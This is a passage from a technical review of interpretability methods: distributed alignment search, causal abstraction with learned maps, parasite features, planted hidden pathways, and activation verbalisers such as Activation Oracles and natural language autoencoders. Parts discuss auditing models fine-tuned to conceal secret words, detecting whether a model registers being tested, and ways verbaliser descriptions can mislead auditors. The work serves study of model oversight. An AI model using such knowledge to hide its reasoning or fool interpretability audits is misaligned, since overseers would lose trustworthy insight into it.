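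patching along a direction d of length 1: (w·d)(d·Δ)

patching the whole activation: w·Δ

If d₁, d₂ and so on are perpendicular directions that together span the whole space, then

(w·d₁)(d₁·Δ) + (w·d₂)(d₂·Δ) + … = w·Δ

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

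Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in two dimensions, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does patching along (1, 0), the direction in which the activation really changes. The direction halfway between Δ and w does better:

| Direction d | w·d | d·Δ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.924, 0.383) | 1.307 | 0.924 | 1.207 |
| (−0.383, 0.924) | 0.541 | −0.383 | −0.207 |
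| Sum | | | 1.000 |

The first patch moves the activation by (0.854, 0.354). The extra effect comes from the second coordinate, which affects the output even though the source input never changes it. Patching along the second direction has a negative effect because it moves that coordinate back by 0.354. No separate mechanism opposes the feature here, so finding a direction with a negative effect is weak evidence for the cancelling account.

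For one pair of inputs, the largest effect that any single direction can have is

½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

In the three-unit network with inputs 1 and 5, w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (4, 0, 4), so the whole effect is 4 and the maximum is about 8.3. The direction with the maximum effect would raise the output from 1 to about 9.3, even though the source run's output is 5. A search that rewarded larger changes without limit would choose this direction over h₃ and Makelov and colleagues' illusory direction, which each have an effect of 4.

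### Changing only the training objective

Whether DAS exceeds the whole effect depends on its training objective. The usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source answer until the model is almost certain of it, even when the model was much less certain in the source run.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on up to 90 tasks. They started with the last activation before the output. Replacing this activation completely has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, so the reference value, T, is known. They measured every effect as a change in the log odds of the source answer over the base answer.

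When DAS was trained with cross-entropy, the learned direction's effect was significantly above T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. Training DAS from the same random starting directions with a squared error that penalised effects above T as well as below it reduced the median distance from T to 3.0%.

A method trained to reach T can be expected to reach it, but the same network, prompts and starting directions allow either result, so the size of the effect can't be a measurement of the network alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz also ruled out an alternative explanation. In some grammar tasks, the paired sentences differ in the subject noun itself as well as in whether it is singular or plural, and the change of noun might have lowered the whole-activation effect. On pairs that differed only in number, cross-entropy DAS still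 exceeded T in all 84 cases.

The angle between w and the average Δ predicts how far a learned direction can go. When all pairs contrast the same two answers, the maximum as a multiple of T is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The median angle on such tasks was 79.7°, which allows an effect of up to about 3.3 times T. Before any DAS training, this formula predicted the largest effect a search could find, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% depending on the model. The calculation excludes Gemma-2-9B, which limits its final logits and fits the first-order theory less well.

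At 16,489 of 18,221 sites inside the six smallest models, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at the same word and layer. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when combined with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

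Using T as the target for the squared error didn't solve the problem here, because a single site normally produces only part of T. The learned effects still tended to exceed the whole-activation effect, by a median of 0.09 T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used each site's own whole-activation effect as the target, the learned effects stayed close to it.

Much of the excess inside the network comes from attention. Patching along a learned direction can make later positions attend more to the patched word and so take in information that they would not normally use. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their base-run values, 58% of the total excess disappeared. Whole-activation patching kept 90% of its effect under the same restriction.

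On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, the median DAS score is two to three times that of whole-activation patching, depending on the model. Given the findings above, the higher score doesn't show that DAS located the feature more precisely. The benchmark's own selectivity scores support this caution, since DAS did better than whole-activation patching on the median task for only two of nine model sizes.

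### A reporting check for learned directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that anyone who reports a learned effect should compare it with whole-activation patching at the same site:

1. Patch the whole activation, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and use the setting in which the site contributes more. At the last activation before the output, the answer is T.
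2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the reference is not above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five runs of the model per test pair and no further training. The table shows the check applied to Qwen2.5-0.5B and a review that reads "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", with effects given as multiples of T.

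| Site | Learned effect | Reference | Ratio | Share lost with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Last activation before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | none | 88% |

Going only by the learned effects, a researcher would rank "cherished" in layer 10 well above "sweet" in layer 8, but by the reference, "sweet" matters about five times as much as "cherished".

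In GPT-2 small, the check supports Makelov and colleagues' conclusion about the MLP direction, since patching the whole layer had an effect of −8%. But it also shows an excess in the residual direction that they accept, with a ratio of about 1.14. Working in the residual stream, as they advise, protects against pathways that bypass the patch, though DAS can still exaggerate the size of an effect, as it did at the last activation in nearly every case that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested.

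The check doesn't show whether an effect larger than the reference is an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues would interpret it, evidence of hidden causal structure. The first-order theory is also much less accurate inside the network, although the check relies only on measured effects. More importantly, the check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the right one. For example, the illusory direction in the three-unit network has a ratio of exactly 1. A researcher could also train a direction to match the reference, as Tanyel and Ayvaz did, and it would pass the second step whether or not the network represents the feature that way.

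## Matching a network to an algorithm with a learned map, from 2025

Patching along a direction tests a claim about one variable, such as the position of a repeated name. Researchers often want to make the larger claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. Under the theory of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if every variable in the algorithm has a counterpart inside the network, and intervening on a variable affects the algorithm's output in the same way that intervening on its counterpart affects the network's output.

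### Alignment maps and interchange intervention accuracy

A variable in the algorithm can correspond to something other than a single neuron in the network. An alignment map φ is an invertible function that turns an activation into a new list of numbers of the same length, in which separate entries are supposed to hold separate variables.

For example, an algorithm might add three numbers in two steps, first S = a + b and then S + c. Suppose a network does the same task with two hidden units:

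h₁ = a + b + 3c

h₂ = a + b − c

y = (h₁ + h₂)/2 = a + b + c

Neither unit holds S on its own, but this map separates S from c:

φ(h₁, h₂) = ((h₁ + 3h₂)/4, (h₁ − h₂)/4) = (a + b, c)

Take the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6). If the algorithm runs on the base input but takes S from the source, its output is 9 + 3 = 12. The matching intervention on the network goes as follows:

1. Run both inputs. The activations are (12, 0) for the base and (27, 3) for the source.
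2. Apply φ, which gives (3, 3) and (9, 6).
3. Replace the base's first entry with the source's, which gives (9, 3).
4. Apply the inverse of φ, which gives the activation (18, 6), and let the network continue. Its output is (18 + 6)/2 = 12.

The two outputs agree. Patching h₁ directly would have given 13.5, and patching h₂ would have given 7.5. The IIA of a map is the share of input pairs for which the two outputs agree.

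DAS usually allows only rotations as maps, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. One reason to want more flexible maps is that some language models seem to represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, which a single direction can't capture.

### The triviality theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that causal abstraction becomes trivial if the map can be any invertible function. Every algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

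- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activation in any layer.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some activation in that layer would make the network give that answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
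- The network solves the task.

Some networks violate the second assumption by discarding differences between inputs, and some language models violate the third because they can't output certain tokens. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy the second, and they cite evidence that the third is close to true in practice. The assumptions therefore exclude few of the networks that researchers want to explain.

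The core of the proof is easiest to follow for an algorithm with one intermediate variable. Let φ turn each activation into two numbers (u, r), where u is supposed to hold the variable. Choose φ so that no two inputs share a value of u or a value of r. Patching source j into base i then produces the pair (uⱼ, rᵢ).

No ordinary input produces this pair, so we can choose which activation the inverse map returns for it. The pair identifies both inputs, which determine the algorithm's answer. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network give that answer. Slightly different activations give the same answer, so we have infinitely many to choose from and can assign a different one to each pair.

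The inverse map is in effect a lookup table. For 1,000 inputs, it has 999,000 entries, one for each ordered pair of different inputs, and each entry holds an activation that produces the required answer. The map performs the algorithm's computation, and the network's later layers only turn the chosen activation into an output. The IIA is 100%, but a researcher learns nothing about how the network normally computes its answer.

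Earlier work had already found several algorithms that fit the same small network. The theorem shows that with unrestricted maps, even a perfect IIA can't rule out any algorithm for the task.

### High IIA on untrained networks

Even if such a map exists, gradient descent might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity, using rotations as the linear maps and small invertible neural networks as the non-linear ones.

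The first task was hierarchical equality. The network receives four short vectors and must decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. One natural algorithm computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. In a trained three-layer network, linear maps matched this algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the first. With a non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher who used only linear maps might have concluded that the network holds the two equalities in its early layers, but this apparent location depended on the choice of map.

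The most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights, in the best of five runs. But for another algorithm, which stores a copy of the first vector and computes the answer from that, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for this algorithm too, but Sutter and colleagues think their learned maps were too small to express it.

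A later experiment tested indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest models learned the task, but a non-linear map reached near-perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. These models do not meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so this result does not follow from the theorem. A learned map can apparently supply an ability that the network lacks.

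Training still reduced how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training, while maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

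### Linear maps, new inputs and complexity

One answer to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, which are not flexible enough to work as arbitrary lookup tables. The Pythia results give this some support. But the researcher then has to assume that the network represents the relevant variables linearly, which is part of what they want to find out. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear representations in this case but admit that they can't formally justify the preference. The linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

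Testing on new inputs is another possible safeguard, since a lookup table has no entries for them. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map for indirect object identification achieved only low IIA. But their main results also came from held-out test data, and those maps succeeded even on untrained models. New sentences with familiar names were not enough, so a test on new inputs reveals memorisation only if the inputs are new in the right respect.

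A researcher can also report IIA for maps of increasing complexity, as Sutter and colleagues did over the course of training. This is more informative than a single score. For example, if a one-layer map works on the trained model but not on the untrained one, training made the variable easier to extract. But researchers have not agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity. Probing researchers faced the same problem and never settled how much complexity to allow.

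### Subject gender and verb number

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that allowing only linear maps doesn't solve the problem either. They start with an obviously false algorithm for English, in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are".

Suppose we add one neuron to a language model that handles verbs correctly. The neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model does. We can write the activation as (g, n), where g is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and n determines the verb. The model outputs "is" if n is negative and "are" if n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so we set n to −0.5 for each.

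Now patch "woman" into "man" along the direction halfway between the two, v = (1, 1)/√2:

v·s − v·b = 0.5/√2 − (−1.5/√2) = 2/√2

patched activation = (−1, −0.5) + (2/√2)(1, 1)/√2 = (0, 0.5)

The model now outputs "are". Patching "man" into "woman" gives (0, −1.5), and the model outputs "is". Gender appears to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. The learned map links two directions that the model does not link. The discriminative direction separates the inputs, and the steering direction changes the output. The dormant-pathway illusion combines directions in a similar way, but there the model does not normally use the steering direction. Here it does so whenever the subject is plural.

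### When a linear map can find a parasite

Real models often encode properties that a given task doesn't need, though they have no artificial gender neuron. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can find a parasite feature under three conditions. One direction must separate the two classes of input, and a different direction must control the output. The map turns differences along the first direction into movements along the second, and it can amplify them. Third, the amplification must be large enough for any difference between the classes to flip the output, but small enough that differences within a class don't flip it.

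Suppose subjects of different genders differ by at least 2 along the discriminative direction, and subjects of the same gender by at most 0.1. If a movement of 1.5 along the steering direction always flips the verb and a movement of less than 0.5 never does, any amplification between 0.75 and 5 will work. These conditions don't require the model to connect gender with number.

A rotation can't amplify differences, so the theorem for rotations has stricter conditions. The classes must be far apart compared with the distance needed to flip the output, and the inputs within each class must lie close together along both directions.

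Both proofs also assume that the unpatched model already gives the algorithm's answers, which is not among the listed conditions. Patching "woman" into itself changes nothing, so the model still outputs "is" where the false algorithm requires "are". The experiment on gender and verbs therefore trained the map to leave the model's preference unchanged for such pairs. This means the theorem's full equivalence does not hold for this example, although patching one gender into the other still has the misleading effect.

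In the experiments, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole activation and then applies an invertible linear transformation to two of the resulting coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this map made the subject's gender control the verb's number on sentences held out from training, and did so more strongly than a rotation.

The problem also affected rotations. In the best layer of GPT-2 Medium, patching along a direction found with a rotation made the intended verb form about 13 times more likely relative to the other, averaged over test pairs. The more flexible map did no better there. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best factors were about 8 for rotations and 17 for the more flexible map.

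### The carry in two-digit addition

The same failure is more worrying for a plausible algorithm than for an implausible one in which gender controls verb number. One benchmark for interpretability methods suggests that language models add two-digit numbers by computing the sum of the ones digits, the sum of the tens digits and a variable that records whether to carry a one. For the base prompt "The sum of 27 and 64 is", the answer is 91 and the carry is 1. If a patch replaces the carry with the value from 18 + 11, which is 0, the model should answer 81.

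Rotations fail to find such a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B. The slightly more flexible map finds a two-dimensional subspace in layer 20 that steers the sums as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed this subspace from the activation and let the model continue:

| Subspace removed | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| The one found by the map | 98.8% |
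| Random two-dimensional subspaces, 10 trials | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

About 45% of random two-digit sums require a carry from the ones digits, so a model that lost this information and never carried would get almost half of its answers wrong. The model got only an extra 0.3% wrong. That is slightly more than the usual variation between random subspaces, but far too little to suggest that the model depends on this subspace for carrying.

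Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat the ablation as strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the subspace. Llama might normally use the subspace and switch to another route when it is removed, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads. The result also doesn't show that Llama has no carry variable, because the model could represent one non-linearly. The ablation test can't be applied to gender and verbs, because a model that never performs the task has no accuracy that ablation could reduce.

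In a further experiment, which works like a null control, the researchers kept the same inputs but trained maps to make the carry change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. No sensible addition algorithm would use a carry that adds 7, for example, yet the maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. The success with 10 is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the carry to compute sums.

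Parasite features also weaken the case for relying on tests with new inputs. For sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", Llama should judge the sentiment from the adjectives. Sutter, Yao and colleagues instead trained a map to control sentiment through the subject's topic, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. When they tested the map on different nouns and adjectives, patching between topics still made the intended judgement about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The match wasn't perfect, because patching between subjects of the same topic also changed the model's judgement.

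### A geometric check

The more flexible map has two coordinates, so its results can be plotted on a plane. Sutter, Yao and colleagues covered the plane with points, moved a random test prompt to each one and recorded how the model's output changed. They then marked where the unpatched prompts lay.

For a faithful feature, each class of prompts should lie in the region that produces that class's output. The same kind of map showed this pattern when trained on actual number agreement, with singular subjects in the region for singular verbs and plural subjects in the region for plural verbs. For gender and the carry, the two classes were clearly separated, but both lay in a region where the output didn't change. The regions that changed the output were further out, along a line perpendicular to the one that separated the classes.

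The positions of the prompts are better evidence than the right angle between the two lines. An invertible linear transformation can stretch the plane, so lines that are perpendicular in the drawing may not be perpendicular in the model's activations. But the transformation can't move a prompt from one output region to another. Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat perpendicular directions as only one sign that two features are unrelated, and they have no complete definition of when two directions operate independently.

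### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Moving a prompt to an arbitrary point in the plane can put the network in a state that ordinary inputs never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting activations divergent representations. Even simple patches can create them. If ordinary activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Divergence occurred in the paper's experiments with DAS, SAE reconstructions and mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two classes' average activations.

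Divergence is harmless to many claims if the rest of the network ignores it. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output after the patch. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that contains the unit

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The inputs to this layer are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit is 0 for all four. Adding the mean difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This raises the unit to 0.5, which alone makes the network choose class A. Adding the same difference to the second class B input also makes the network choose class A, but through a different unit that it normally uses for that class. We can't tell from the network's choices which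 patch worked through the unit that is normally 0.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A hidden pathway undermines a claim about how the network normally works, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output. A patch can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts, and nobody can test every context.

Grant and colleagues reduced divergence by adding a term to DAS training that pulls each patched activation towards the average of ordinary activations with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought patched activations closer to ordinary ones without lowering IIA. But the term reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and they concede they have no general way to tell the two apart.

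### Planted pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect the pernicious cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to determine which successful patches had depended on them.

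On a task about gendered pronouns, two common measures of distance from ordinary activations did worse than chance, for every model, at distinguishing genuine patching successes from those that relied on a planted pathway. This happened because the patches that relied on the planted pathway tended to be closer to ordinary activations.

Liu and Chen's own test limits each neuron in the layers after the patch to the range of values it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance, when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the scores in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A more elaborate version did better in some cases, but not reliably.

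When the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task depended mostly on those pathways. Liu and Chen had made the pathways powerful, so the result shows that DAS uses an easy shortcut when one exists, but not how often real models contain one. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut the share of successes that depended mostly on the pathways to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

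In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard patching methods relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. The main exception was a version of DAS that was barred from using the most obvious directions. When it excluded only a few directions, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B relied heavily on these neurons.

The low rate for standard methods is reassuring only about hidden pathways that involve out-of-range neurons. On the planted pathways, the same measurement detected 80% to 94% of the cases with such neurons but at most 2.6% of the cases without them. It could easily miss parasite features, since their steering directions may be ones the model regularly uses.

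## Models and agents that write the explanations, from 2025

A verbaliser is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words. It doesn't require a researcher to think of an algorithm first, as a learned map does. Its output is easier to read than a list of features or a patching score, but it can write a plausible description without using the activations.

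### Activation Oracles and natural language autoencoders

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers to answer questions about activations. An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the target, the model under study. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and one placeholder token for each activation. After an early layer, the researchers add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

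new activation = h + |h| · v/|v|

The scaling gives the added vector the same norm as h. The oracle then trains on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the instructions in the target's system prompt, some are yes/no questions about a text, and the rest require the oracle to produce up to 20 tokens from before or after the activations.

An oracle succeeds if it answers correctly on new tasks, mainly ones involving models that conceal information. The Taboo task uses 20 models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of the four main tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier method, including those that only prompt the model.

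Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. Anthropic introduced them in a paper by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and Chalnev independently developed a similar design in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. An autoencoder uses two copies of the target. The verbaliser describes an activation h, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Training has two stages:

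1. Claude summarises many snippets of text. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
2. The verbaliser writes new descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards those that lead to a small error |h − ĥ|², where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor trains to reduce the same error. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's style close to what it learned in the first stage.

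The success criterion is explained variance, as it is for SAEs. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

Anthropic uses these descriptions to form hypotheses during audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and references to Russian appeared in the descriptions long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. Finding this data confirmed the hypothesis independently of the autoencoder.

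### Answers from the input text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether verbalisers need activations to pass the usual benchmarks. They tested two older designs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the target model without further training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), a forerunner of Activation Oracles, trains the copy to answer questions. The benchmark covers six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For comparison, they gave the same model the question and the original input text, without activations.

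| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, with activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, with activations | 38% | 27% |
| Input text only | 64% | 68% |

If the input mentions the United States, a language model can name the dollar from its own knowledge. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the target had retrieved the currency.

Li and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. To test for it, they fine-tuned targets on biographies of invented people whom the verbaliser had never encountered. Each person had six attributes, including a country and a favourite food. The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions:

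- In the original, the attributes fit the associations of each person's name. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, and the text-only baseline 36%.
- In the shuffled version, the attributes no longer fit the names, and LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. Given these activations, the verbaliser's answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned.
- In the fantasy version, the attributes are invented too. Both verbalisers scored 0% on all six, although the target had learned them.

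These failures don't prove that the verbalisers missed information in the activations. In a later experiment with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe was only 18% to 38% accurate, so the activations may have contained little that was easy to extract.

The reverse experiment's result is harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues taught the fantasy attributes to the verbaliser but not to the target, so the target could not have supplied them. LIT still gave the fantasy answers in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. The lowest figure is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten answers, but the highest is well above it.

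### Text inversion

A verbaliser that receives only activations can still reconstruct the input text and work from that. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama. This copy averaged 64% accuracy across the six kinds of fact, the same as LIT.

Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, call this text inversion. Activation Oracles get plenty of practice at it, since about 600,000 of their million training examples ask for nearby tokens. Jakkli and colleagues therefore tested the published oracles on tasks where nearby text doesn't help:

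- The oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target had written any of it. It kept producing the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369.
- The target worked on pairs of problems, one complete and one with a necessary fact missing. The oracle received activations from phrases that occurred in both cases, such as "No, because it's a". It gave the same verdict for both in 53 of 54 cases.
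- The oracle had to detect whether a user's stated preference had changed the target's answer, although the target's reasoning never mentioned the preference. It scored 0.60, where chance is 0.5. A probe scored 0.77 on the same activations, but on its own training data.

The arithmetic result is the weakest of the three because the target may not have computed the answer by then. The probe also has to be tested on new data before its score can show that the oracle missed something.

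The oracles did a little better at explaining why a model was about to reconsider a step in its reasoning. About 10% of their answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after Jakkli and colleagues removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. They then edited the earlier reasoning so that the target model reconsidered for a different reason, but kept the tokens whose activations the oracle received. In 15 edited cases, every correct update to the oracle's answer repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

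The oracle's own knowledge is a second confound. On topics that Chinese models are trained to avoid, such as Tiananmen, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Jakkli and colleagues recommend running the oracle without activations as a standard check, which would be a null control for this kind of method. They also found a case where the method succeeded. An oracle detected that they had steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, while a language model reading the output did not detect it.

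### Secret words and hidden attributes

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) give the best answer to the text-inversion objection in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four language models with published autoencoders. Each copy learned to hint at a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. All three copies received the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The researchers used each base model's verbaliser without further training.

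Over the shared text, the descriptions contained a copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text and the verbaliser were the same for all three copies, the difference must have come from the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that autoencoders still reconstruct activations well when the target has been lightly fine-tuned.

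Secret words may be an unusually easy case. Karvonen and colleagues mention the concern that narrow fine-tuning makes a model's activations easier to read, and they used secret-word models whose training data was 90% ordinary chat to reduce this effect. Naming a hidden word at some positions is also weak evidence that the other claims in a description are accurate.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 question wordings, Qwen did better reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the text.

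Bazzani and Mossing interpret this as knowledge that Qwen has but can't report when asked. The verbaliser might also be making the inference itself from text it recovers, because it first trained on descriptions written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The text does contain the information, since Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone.

### What a successful reconstruction shows

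A good reconstruction shows that a description carries enough information for the reconstructor to rebuild much of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation without being correct about what the activation does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out.

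Suppose the verbaliser swaps the words "cat" and "dog" in everything it writes. If the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation, the reconstructions and the score stay the same, but a person who reads the descriptions will be wrong about every cat and dog.

Training can produce misleading descriptions even without such a deliberate swap. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* started the verbaliser's training with bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. According to Denamganaï's summary, the resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the standard one, but judges rated only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

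Descriptions can also technically meet the requirement by copying the input. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it explained 64% of the variance. One of their autoencoders, which received activations from 12 positions, explained about 80%. Its descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard design. Copied text is accurate, but an auditor who already has the text learns nothing from it.

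Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the reconstructor doesn't depend on the exact wording, though a consistent swap of meanings could survive a paraphrase. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing true ones harmed reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy for checking individual claims.

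Throughout training, the verbaliser often made false claims about the input, though they were usually close to the topic. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, it named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and give less weight to single details.

Denamganaï tested how much a reader can learn from the details. For each of about 95 conversations with each of two models, a language model wrote a true account and several rivals with one or two false claims. A judge model then ranked the accounts using either the transcript or a description of one activation. The gain was

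(score − floor) / (perfect score − floor)

where the floor is the judge's score with evidence from the wrong conversation. With the transcript, the gain was between 92% and 100%. With the descriptions, it was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. An Activation Oracle's answer in place of the description gave 19%. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, a task on which the gains for Qwen were between 58% and 74%.

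An auditor would just read the transcript in these cases. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which an auditor can't tell from the transcript. A linear probe detected from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint.

Intervening on a model can provide evidence that reconstructing its activations can't provide. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude's activation while it was writing a couplet, changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse", and reconstructed an activation from each version. Adding the difference between the two to Claude's activation changed the rhyme about half the time. They also found that descriptions mentioned being tested more often during safety tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the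 tests more realistic.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. They point out that a state representing an artificial-looking prompt would respond the same way as a belief about being tested. The interventions therefore support a causal connection, but they do not establish that the verbaliser's interpretation of the state is correct.

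### Reducing invented claims

Training longer for reconstruction doesn't reliably make descriptions more useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, scores on every evaluation improved over the first 100 training rounds. Between rounds 100 and 500, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how Qwen solved maths problems and at identifying a book's period.

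The two researchers then rewarded the verbaliser for true claims about the text and penalised it for false ones, using another model as the judge. When they applied this reward throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. When they applied it only in a final 50 rounds, the claims became substantially more accurate, and the only clear loss was in detecting concepts that the researchers had injected. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) changes the training questions to make text inversion less useful, and reports modest but significant reductions in vagueness and invented content.

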